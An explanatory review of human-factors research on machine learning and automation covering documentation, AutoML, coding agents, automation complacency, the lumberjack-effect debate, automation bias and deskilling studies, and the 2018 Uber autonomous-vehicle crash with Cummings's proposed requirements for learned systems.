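Suppose the old survey contains 95 per cent *A* and 5 per cent *B*, and the new one contains 60 per cent *A* and 40 per cent *B*. A *B* is four times as likely as an *A* to produce a particular observation. With the old proportions, the odds in favour of *B* are 4 × 5/95, or 0.21, so the model classifies the object as *A*. With the new proportions, the odds are 4 × 40/60, or 2.7, so the right answer is *B*. The model would keep reporting the kinds of object astronomers already knew about, although a better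 telescope is meant partly to find others.

Wenskovitch and Jaodand match human factors methods to these pitfalls. Task analysis, which breaks a job into steps, could show where a new model would fit into existing work. Diagrams could show which decisions belong to the astronomer and which to the model, and questionnaires could measure trust and mental workload. They suggest addressing the unrepresentative sample with mission analysis, a method from cockpit design that divides an operation into phases and identifies the information needed in each. They concede that most of the discipline's data-collection methods are for gathering data from people. Mission analysis might prompt an astronomer to ask whether the old survey has enough faint objects, but correcting for any shortage is a statistical problem.

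Some of the practical guidance that data scientists ask for already exists. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) is a general guide, updated annually. *How to set up your first machine learning project in astronomy* (Buchner and Fotopoulou, 2025) is written for astronomers and stresses defining the problem clearly.

### Documentation

Data scientists often lack information that somebody else once had, such as what a column of data means or which version of a package a model needs. Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are meant to preserve such information. A datasheet explains why people created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model's intended uses, the data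 used to evaluate it and how well it performs for different groups or under different conditions.

In the runway example, staff at a snowy airport could learn from a datasheet that all the photographs were taken in summer. For that to work, the developers must realise that the season matters and take the time to write it down, mostly for people they will never meet, and someone at the airport must read it.

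People often do not keep such records, even when they have tools for it. Some of Baweja's participants knew of software for tracking hyperparameters, but data scientists did not use it consistently. *Constructing Impactful Machine Learning Research for Astronomy* (2023) says that reporting of machine learning's drawbacks and best practices is often incomplete in astronomy.

Automatic records take developers less work. One of the AutoML users whom Xin and colleagues interviewed had a tool that wrote the documentation needed for legal compliance. Another valued being able to leave a successor a full history of the work. Software can log every setting but not the reasons for a person's decisions, such as why a returned pair of boots counted as a purchase. These accounts support keeping records, which auditors also need, but they do not measure whether a datasheet or model card leads to better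 models.

### Visualisation

The Stanford HAI article *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023) describes how a visualisation tool can help experts correct a model's mistakes. The model sorted thousands of items from online clothes shops into 14 types and was right only 61 per cent of the time. The tool drew each item as a dot, coloured by type, so that an expert could spot a red dot in a purple cluster and correct its label. Users need to know the data well enough to tell a wrong label from an unusual garment. They also need to know how the plot works, because the algorithm that draws it can show clusters that do not exist in the data.

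Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on interactive visualisations for model developers, choosing only papers that explained how a tool could change some part of a model or its data. In 27 of them somebody made such a change, and in 15 of those the person was an expert rather than one of the tool's designers working through an example. Only 19 papers described or measured the effect on the model or its development. In one case, a visualisation led an expert to alter a network's design, which reduced its error by 9 per cent.

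The other 33 papers report neither a positive nor a negative effect, so they do not show that their tools failed. The positive results may not carry over to ordinary work. Many papers used standard datasets such as ImageNet, and in three the researchers served as the experts. Only five papers involved both machine-learning experts and experts in the subject, although many of the tools required both kinds of knowledge.

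Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, who both worked for the visualisation company Tableau, found that many of the practitioners they studied made only limited use of visualisation with AutoML. The practitioners objected that good charts took too long to make and slowed down a process whose main attraction was speed.

### Automated model selection

An AutoML tool automates the trial and error that Baweja's participants found tiring. It picks a type of model and its hyperparameters, trains the model, scores it on data held back from training, and tries again. Six hyperparameters with five possible values each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. At ten minutes per combination, one machine would need 108 days to try them all, so the tool tries only some of them. The user can help by ruling out unpromising models or narrowing the ranges, but this requires some of the expertise the tool was supposed to replace.

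Users found the tools helpful. On a five-point scale, participants in Xin and colleagues' study rated the improvement in speed at an average of 4.1 and the improvement in results at 3.88. One reviewed 50 models in the time colleagues working by hand took to review two or three. An experienced researcher said a tool had found better models than any she would have tried. But a novice took longer than before because the tool kept suggesting new kinds of model to explore.

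Trying many models also creates a statistical trap. Suppose that a tool scores 50 models on 1,000 examples, and that every model has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1000}}\approx0.0095$$

or about one percentage point. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 50 will on average reach about 92 per cent, although it is no better than the rest. Real models share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but the user still needs to keep a separate final test, as Cummings and Li did.

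The user must also look for leakage, which occurs when the training data contain a clue to the answer that will be missing in real use. For example, a lender's records might include the date debt collectors first called, which reveals that the borrower stopped paying. One participant reported that an AutoML tool detected leakage only when a feature matched the answer almost perfectly.

Six of the 16 AutoML users Xin and colleagues interviewed went back to building models by hand for their most important projects, because they had to justify the design. Inspecting the tool's work did not always help. One participant could look at every network the tool had tried and still had no idea what the networks were doing. Xin and colleagues conclude that designers should drop the name "AutoML" and aim for a partnership between user and tool instead of full automation, which they considered infeasible.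 The participants worked this way and believed it gave better results, but the researchers did not compare the partnership with the user or the tool working alone.

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's participants were more divided about keeping people involved. They feared that untrained users would automate bad decisions, and one wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. Yet one manager who saw plenty of room for human involvement also said that his industry was cutting out manual steps wherever it could. Only eight of the 29 participants used AutoML regularly or had teams that did, so many of these opinions were about tools that people were still testing or had no plans to use. In *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022) argue that AutoML should make human involvement optional, which could reconcile the two positions.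 They expect defining the problem to be the last task that requires a person.

### Handing the work to agents

By 2026, software was doing some data preparation, a task many of the AutoML users in 2021 doubted it could ever take over. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) describes commercial agents that clean and reorganise spreadsheets, repair formulas and draw charts while a person directs the wider analysis. Agents can also help rebuild other people's models. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) report replications by a coding agent, and they have released the prompts and twelve of its workspaces for others to check.

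Scientists also want this help with high-performance computing, which many of Baweja's participants had to teach themselves. *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study at a research facility, found that scientists there would most value help with the facility's software, complex plots and code for its high-performance computers. However, the facility's data analysis group saw a risk that users would start bringing it problems with AI-written code.

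Knowledge of the subject still matters. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), coding agents wrote and ran an analysis of particle collider data, while physicists set the goals, reviewed the outputs and made the physics decisions. The physicists had the training to recognise an implausible result. *AI, Humans, and Data Science* (2025) warns that AI tools could let researchers without such training run analyses they do not fully understand, as easy statistical software once did, but on a larger scale. *Large language models are not the problem* (2026) proposes that astronomers should be able to explain and defend every analysis they publish, whatever tools they used.

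Missing version numbers are still a problem. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) covers 325 published experiments on coding agents. A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and passes back the results. The papers gave the exact version of every harness for only 15 experiments. They gave the version of every model for 238, but all the versions included a date in only 30 of those.

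Much of the remaining effort goes into checking. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) draws on a survey and 20 interviews with people who build software-engineering agents. As writing code became easier, their bottlenecks moved towards specifying, evaluating and reviewing the work, and a change of model could break something that had worked. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) relied on shortcuts to make their reviews good enough. Better displays may not make reviews more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's record of its steps. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

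These studies of checking mostly concern software and question-answering, but a wrong choice in cleaning data may be harder to notice than a program crash. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) found that evaluations of AI for data science also largely left out managing and exploring data. Most tested either simple assistants or fully autonomous agents, rather than intermediate arrangements in which a person and an agent share the work.

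## Why do learning and autonomy make a system harder to supervise?

Delegating work to agents leaves data scientists with a lot of checking. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that such supervision gets harder as the machine gets better, a problem she named the automation conundrum in 2017. The more automation a system contains, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and the less able they are to take over. "More" automation can mean more functions, a higher level of automation, longer use or longer sequences of tasks. By that definition, an agent that works alone for an hour is more automated than the same agent stopping for approval at every step.

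Endsley attributes the problem to a loss of situation awareness, and declining vigilance is one of several causes. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching applies wherever very little happens, and the overseer of a more reliable machine has less to notice. Someone who reviews 200 cases a day will meet about two errors a day if the system is right 99 per cent of the time, but only about one in a five-day week if it is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

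Complacency here means watching a machine less closely than its real failure rate warrants, and people can be complacent without being lazy. If a system errs at random in one case out of 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 500 cases is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Most people who have worked through 500 cases will therefore have seen no errors. If they have other duties, it is reasonable for them to turn their attention to those.

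Poor displays can leave even an attentive person uninformed. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) describes cases in which cockpit equipment did not give crews the information they needed about the autopilot. Missing information can compromise safety even when the automation works as its designers intended.

The last cause is that people become less engaged. When they approve a machine's choice, they can skip working out what is going on, which they would have to do before choosing an action themselves. They may also remember less, because people tend to remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read.

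Endsley's evidence from real work includes a list of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, which Valerie Gawron compiled in 2019. In these accidents, pilots had serious difficulty understanding the automation and working with it. Endsley later classified the accidents and judged that 58 per cent involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness, and that 27 per cent involved confusion about what the automation was doing.

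The list shows that trained pilots get into this kind of trouble outside the laboratory, but it does not show that more automation leads to more accidents, because it omits flights where automation prevented an accident or a crew took over successfully. Airliners of that period also relied on rule-following automation, so the list provides little evidence about systems that learn.

### The lumberjack effect

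*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a related pattern, the lumberjack effect: "The higher the tree, the harder it falls". A high degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine is right, but makes the outcome worse when the machine fails. Endsley's conundrum concerns whether the person is ready to step in, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns how well the person and the machine perform together, and includes the benefits of automation as well as the harm.

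Automation has the benefit of freeing some of the operator's attention, which the operator then turns to something else. As a result, the operator loses track of the automated task and, when the automation fails, has to take over without knowing the current situation.

Driving research partly supports this account. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) compares manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, but the driver must still attend to the road, while a highly automated car lets the driver turn to other tasks. With either system, drivers who did other tasks were less aware of the situation than drivers in full manual control. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier results on mental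 workload in partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that the driver's workload was at an unsuitable level, and others found that it was much the same as in manual driving.

### When a better machine leaves a worse result

Fewer errors can get through even when the overseer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system handles 10,000 cases and is right 99 per cent of the time. It makes 100 errors, and an overseer who catches 80 per cent of them lets 20 through. A new version is right 99.9 per cent of the time and makes only 10 errors. The overseer now trusts the system and rarely sees it fail, so catches just 30 per cent of the errors and lets 7 through.

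In general, if *N* is the number of cases, *e* the system's error rate and *c* the share of errors that the overseer catches, the number of uncaught errors is

$$U = N\,e\,(1-c)$$

Each error is now more likely to go uncaught (70 per cent instead of 20), but the number of uncaught errors has fallen from 20 to 7. The change is a net loss only if the remaining errors are, on average, more than about 2.9 times (20/7) as harmful as the earlier ones.

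Developers may find it easiest to fix common mistakes, which would leave the errors that occur in rare and dangerous conditions. An overseer who is out of the loop may also respond later, so the same error does more damage.

A smaller improvement in accuracy could make outcomes worse even if the errors are no more harmful. In the example, the share of errors that get through rises by a factor of 3.5, from 20 to 70 per cent, so the system's error rate must fall by more than that factor for fewer errors to get through. If accuracy rose only to 99.5 per cent and the overseer relaxed just as much, the system would make 50 errors and 35 would get through. An organisation deciding whether to install the new version would therefore need to know both how accurate it is and how its overseers perform with it.

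### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

Researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect occurs among experienced people doing complex work. The main evidence for the effect is a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. It covers 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties,

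$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition has the higher result, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower one. For example, suppose that after a failure people perform best with low automation, worst with medium and in between with high. Performance is lower in the more automated condition in two of the three pairs and higher in one, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Tau would be +1 if performance always rose with automation and −1 if it always fell.

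| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages point in the predicted direction, though the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Results varied a good deal between individual experiments. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, four found no effect and two found that awareness rose with automation.

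The trade-off looked sharpest when designers went from automating the analysis of information to automating the choice of action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This result matters for autonomous systems because they choose actions themselves. However, judging by the values given for each experiment, the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six.

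The meta-analysis has other limits. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. A small experiment that missed a real effect could therefore count as evidence that there was none. Most participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed operating crews worked through realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned the value of predictive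 models and said that their own approach, which did not rely mainly on such models, had developed over twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) The automation in the simulator was a computerised guide that helped operators run test procedures. A valve in the plant failed, but the guide did not. A more automated guide might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, so the result does not show what would happen if the guide itself gave bad advice.

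They also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. Someone with good general knowledge of the plant could answer this without knowing whether a particular valve was open. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and his colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. The study had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

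These objections are not equally strong. Many real failures begin outside the automation, for instance when a broken sensor gives it false readings, so a faulty valve is a relevant test, though not a complete one. The small sample seriously weakens the study's findings of no effect. In a simple comparison of eight crews under two conditions, the average difference would need to be about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews for an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance. But the small sample does not explain why measured awareness rose. The strongest objection to that finding is the criticism of the awareness measure.

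Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They have since argued that no measure of awareness has been validated well enough for use in process control. If they are right, the objection to their measure applies to the alternatives too, but the rise they reported is still just as hard to interpret.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators doing complex work, and they say it is an open question whether the effect applies there. The laboratory evidence, mostly from students doing simplified tasks, supports a trade-off. The accident record shows that experts can suffer the same kind of failure, but neither source shows how much the risk changes with each added degree of automation.

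### Is AI still unintelligent?

Endsley extends Bainbridge's argument with five ironies of AI. The first, that AI "is still not that intelligent", is a claim about systems in 2023, so later systems can make it out of date.

Endsley gives several reasons why learning systems are harder to supervise. She writes that ChatGPT can only rephrase information in its database and predict likely next words, and that it often makes things up. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, worked on a narrow problem with none of the unusual cases that occur in the real world. Systems that depend on cameras and other sensors struggle with noisy data. She also cites Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's argument that machine learning lacks a model of cause and effect, which a system needs to predict what an action will do or to cope with a new situation.

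The claim about rephrasing is now the weakest of these. It was already inaccurate in 2023, since a language model stores weights and does not look up passages in a database unless developers connect it to one. By 2026, coding agents had replicated published machine-learning papers and analysed particle collider data under physicists' direction. This work involves planning, running code and responding to the results. Such an agent can also change something and observe the effect, which goes beyond finding patterns in existing data. That does not prove that it understands causes in general, but it weakens an argument based on systems that only learned from patterns.

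Other parts of the claim are better supported. Current systems still produce false statements and fail on unusual inputs, and a supervisor cannot rely on them to detect when a task is beyond their ability. How much these failures matter depends on the use. In *Five AI paradoxes*, an interview in the journal of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates offshore safety, Endsley says that people can live with a poor film recommendation but that AI is far from trustworthy enough for safety-critical work.

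She concludes from this first irony that AI will not take over jobs completely and must therefore work well with people. That conclusion can still hold despite the progress made since 2023. An employer needs someone to oversee a system, however intelligent, if it sometimes makes serious errors and a person can catch enough of them to justify the cost.

### Four ironies that may grow with capability

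Endsley's other four ironies concern systems that are capable, adaptive or fluent. If they are right, supervision could become harder as AI improves.

**People understand an AI system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive.** Poor mental models are an old problem with automation. Investigators attributed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, to a new system that pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, the pilots lacked adequate training in turning it off when it activated by mistake. That system followed written rules that its makers could have explained to the pilots, but a learned model has no such rules, so users have to build their mental models from experience. Endsley cites 2021 research by Druce and colleagues, which found that people readily form very inaccurate ideas of how an AI system works and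 are slow to correct them. She adds that even an accurate idea can go out of date when the system changes, and that training for AI systems is often lacking.

**People compensate less well for an AI's shortcomings as the AI becomes more capable.** They can make up for an unreliable machine by watching it more closely when it is likely to have trouble. When they know their own awareness is poor, they tend to act cautiously and look for more information. Both responses depend on people knowing when they need to pay attention, and Endsley argues that they often don't.

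She supports this with her own 2020 review of 37 studies, which found that people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. The likely reasons she lists include a lack of feedback and people not knowing what information they are missing. A weak correlation does not show that people usually overrate themselves, since some may overrate and others underrate. Part of the gap may also come from the measures, if a questionnaire about feeling in control captures something different from a test on what the instruments showed. Still, overseers' confidence in their own awareness is poor evidence that they are aware. The same caution applies to the nuclear crews' reports of being out of the loop, which therefore support the lumberjack effect less strongly than Wickens and his colleagues suggest.

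Endsley's other example is a survey of Tesla drivers that Nordhoff and colleagues published in 2023. Of the drivers surveyed, 46 per cent said that Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, improved their situation awareness. But 45 per cent reported more complacency, 21 per cent said they relied on the system too much, and 15 per cent reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley sees a contradiction between the drivers' belief that their awareness improved and the habits they reported, which reduce it.

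The percentages alone do not prove that individual drivers contradicted themselves, because 46 and 45 per cent add up to less than 100 and the two answers could have come from entirely different people. The figures are also self-reports, which the 37-study review gives reason to distrust, and they do not measure how quickly anyone noticed a hazard. Endsley suggests that both answers could be true of the same driver, because Autopilot may let the driver look around more at some times and encourage inattention at others, making awareness more variable. The danger then lies in the periods of low awareness, if drivers cannot recognise them.

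**The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases.** Users can spot some biases themselves, such as when an image generator keeps drawing a man when asked for a doctor. But in the Norwegian interview, Endsley says that bias is harder to recognise in more advanced and highly trained systems. Developers may not know which biases their data introduced, and users, who are usually different people, know even less about the training. She counts any use of a system outside its training conditions as bias, so the problem extends well beyond the treatment of different groups of people.

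A supervisor who sees the system's answer is also no longer an independent check, because people tend to start from the answer and look for evidence that fits it. Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong, and a doctor working alone would have diagnosed 80 of those 100 correctly. If the doctor sees the AI's answers first and agrees with 70 of the 100 wrong ones, the share of errors caught falls from 80 per cent to 30 per cent. The drop is the same as in the earlier example, but boredom and inattention did not cause it.

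Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that when a system meant only to advise does the analysis, it often automates the decision too, without anyone intending this. They say the person then risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. Such a system can look less automated than it is because the person still formally makes the decision.

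**The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.** People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it. A system that combines many sources into one confident paragraph removes these cues. The paragraph may mix true and false sentences, and readers who take good writing as a sign of knowledge may trust them all equally.

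Endsley cites a 2023 test in which researchers gave ChatGPT 100 questions based on known misinformation, and it produced false narratives for 80. The test used an early version of one product and topics chosen to be difficult. It also measured what the system wrote, not whether readers could tell the false answers from true ones, so it does not test the irony directly. A better test would give readers the same mixture of right and wrong answers in fluent and less fluent forms and compare how many errors they caught in each.

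Endsley supports these four relationships mostly with studies of particular systems, not with comparisons of weaker and stronger AI on the same task, so none of them has been measured as a general law. A more capable system might also be better at estimating its own uncertainty and reporting it to the user, which would make supervision easier. Whether supervision gets harder overall depends on which of these effects is larger, and that could differ between a car and a chatbot.

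### Automation bias and loss of skill with recent AI

Some of the concern about AI and skills rests on research into older automation. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review of 134 studies, treats it as established that poorly designed automation can make people complacent and worse at maintaining their skills. More recent experiments have studied automation that is a learned model.

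Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested automation bias in a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a version of ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three cases. That group scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for the other group. The physicians' training evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice.

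No group in the trial worked without AI, so it cannot show how much harm the bad advice did compared with no advice. Some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other group. Errors in half the cases are also far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate. That error rate could have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be in practice, where errors are rarer and the automation conundrum predicts less careful checking.

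Loss of skill is harder to study, because researchers have to observe the same people working without the system. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this in a 2025 study at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor works. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

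The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors were experienced, so the drop cannot be explained by beginners who had never learned the skill.

However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without access to AI, and the patients before and after were different people. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but a change in workload or in which patients came for examination could still explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's marks. An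 employer would need to respond differently to each, since practice can restore a lost skill but may not change a habit of waiting for prompts. A longer trial that randomly assigned doctors to periods with and without AI could help separate these explanations.

In some fields, researchers have hardly begun to test AI together with the people who will use it. Yin and Ho (2026), in *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, graded 52 studies by strength of evidence. Of these, 31 tested a model only on the kind of data used to develop it, and 14 tested it on existing data from other sources. Only five were reader studies, in which doctors assess cases, and two tested a model on new patients as they came in. None was a randomised trial. Studies like these can establish how accurate a model is, but they leave its effect on doctors almost unknown.

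Bainbridge worried about successors who would never acquire a skill. A 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin addresses that problem more directly. They asked 52 software developers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half with an AI assistant and half without. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged about 50 per cent and the others about 67 per cent. The assistant did not make the developers significantly faster.

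The quiz came soon after a single session, so it does not show whether the gap would last or whether developers who use AI every day would catch up. How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Developers who asked it to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, though the groups were small and the developers chose for themselves how to use it.

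## How should requirements and testing change?

Engineers shape much of a supervisor's job before anyone uses the system, by writing requirements that state what the system must do and which tasks fall to people. In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, Cummings argues that learned models call for changes to requirements and to the tests that check them. Her main example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

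### The Uber crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its automated driving system in a Volvo XC90. An employee sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

Cummings blames two design decisions for the crash. The designers chose not to alert the safety driver when the car's vision system had trouble identifying a possible threat, and they did not give the car a way to detect a distracted driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline that can be used to check her account.

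| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
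| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppressed braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

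Uber had introduced the one-second delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Cummings is right about the missing alert, although the classifications in the timeline came from radar and lidar (laser ranging) rather than cameras. She is also right that the car could not detect distraction. It had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

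The two accounts differ more on causes. Cummings writes that the two design decisions led directly to the death. The NTSB says the probable cause was that the driver failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her, and it lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. The driver was streaming a television show and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. But the NTSB also calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber should have planned for.

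The alert Cummings discusses would have given the driver only about 0.2 seconds more to respond. It would have come 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car suppressed braking, and she looked up unprompted about one second before the impact. She then took almost all of that second to start steering. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

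A useful alert would therefore have had to sound while the software was still switching between classifications. The second change came 4.2 seconds before impact, which would have left time to brake. But if the classification of harmless objects also changed every few minutes, drivers would soon have learned to ignore the alert.

### The latent functionality gap

What Cummings calls a latent functionality gap arises when engineers assume that a system can do more than it can. A person then has to do the missing work, and may have no warning and too little time or information. In Tempe, the missing work was recognising someone crossing in the middle of a block.

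Uber knew part of this, so "latent" describes the driver's position in those last seconds better than it describes what the company knew. Its training course used motorised dummies to stand in for jaywalking pedestrians, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The company had therefore given the driver the task and some practice at it, but no signal that the task had begun.

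Uber also left the driver with more to do by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's later simulations of the crash with its equipment switched on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

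About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped sending a second employee in each car to sit beside the driver and note unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave this job to the driver, who had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Nobody else was there to notice a hazard or a driver using a phone.

### Fourteen considerations for requirements

Cummings lists fourteen questions for engineers to settle while they write requirements. Four are about the model's brittleness: when, where and how it fails, which real-world constraints make it fail, how its context of use varies, and whether the requirements need to state an acceptable level of uncertainty.

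Five more deal with the work that brittleness creates for people. Engineers should identify new tasks and work out when a person can make up for the model's weaknesses. They should weigh brittleness against human bias when deciding whether people and machines should work separately or together, and provide backup for critical decisions. They should also ask whether people could help spot deliberate attacks without becoming overloaded.

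The remaining five concern the limits of human and machine competence. Cummings wants engineers to map those limits and tell users about them. She also wants engineers to study how time pressure affects decisions, how failures affect trust, what explanations real users need, and when it is worth showing users the model's reasoning.

Most of these entries begin with "determine" or "investigate", so they are questions for engineers to answer. A tester cannot check a system against them until somebody turns the answers into requirements. Three of the entries show what this could have meant for Uber.

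**Where is the model brittle?** Engineers could have tested the software on recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks, including some pushing bicycles, and counted how often the classification changed. This might have led to a requirement that the software keep an object's past positions even when its classification changes. Uber made that change after the crash. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car braked in time, though Uber ran this simulation itself on a case it already knew about.

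**What new tasks does this create?** With Volvo's automatic braking off, the driver had to do the emergency braking during the one-second delay. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Uber could have required that the factory system stay on, or that closed-track trials show drivers could respond as quickly as that system after a long period of only watching. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to keep the factory system on.

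**Where does human competence end?** Research on automation had already shown that people are poor at watching a reliable machine. On an earlier lap of the same road, Uber's driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car doing 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres. The requirements could have included a system that detects when the driver looks away for more than, say, two seconds and sounds a warning. Uber later installed a camera that does much the same and also notifies a supervisor.

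All three requirements are easier to write after the crash than before. Engineers cannot tell from Cummings's list which of a model's many weaknesses will matter most. But Uber could have foreseen the weakness that mattered here, because it was already training drivers to deal with it.

### New quality requirements

Engineers specify what a system must do and also set quality requirements, such as reliability and maintainability, which they call "ilities". Cummings revises three of these and adds two.

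| Quality | What Cummings asks for |
|---|---|
| Usability | Users can see the system's limits, test how its answers change with the inputs where appropriate, and give feedback after updates |
| Suitability | Engineers map which other processes would suffer if the model failed |
| Sustainability | Staff track changes in conditions, software, drift and misuse, and keep a record of incidents |
| Auditability | Auditors periodically check the data and models, with help from automated tools |
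| Passive vulnerability | Engineers find and reduce weaknesses that an attacker could exploit by altering the surroundings |

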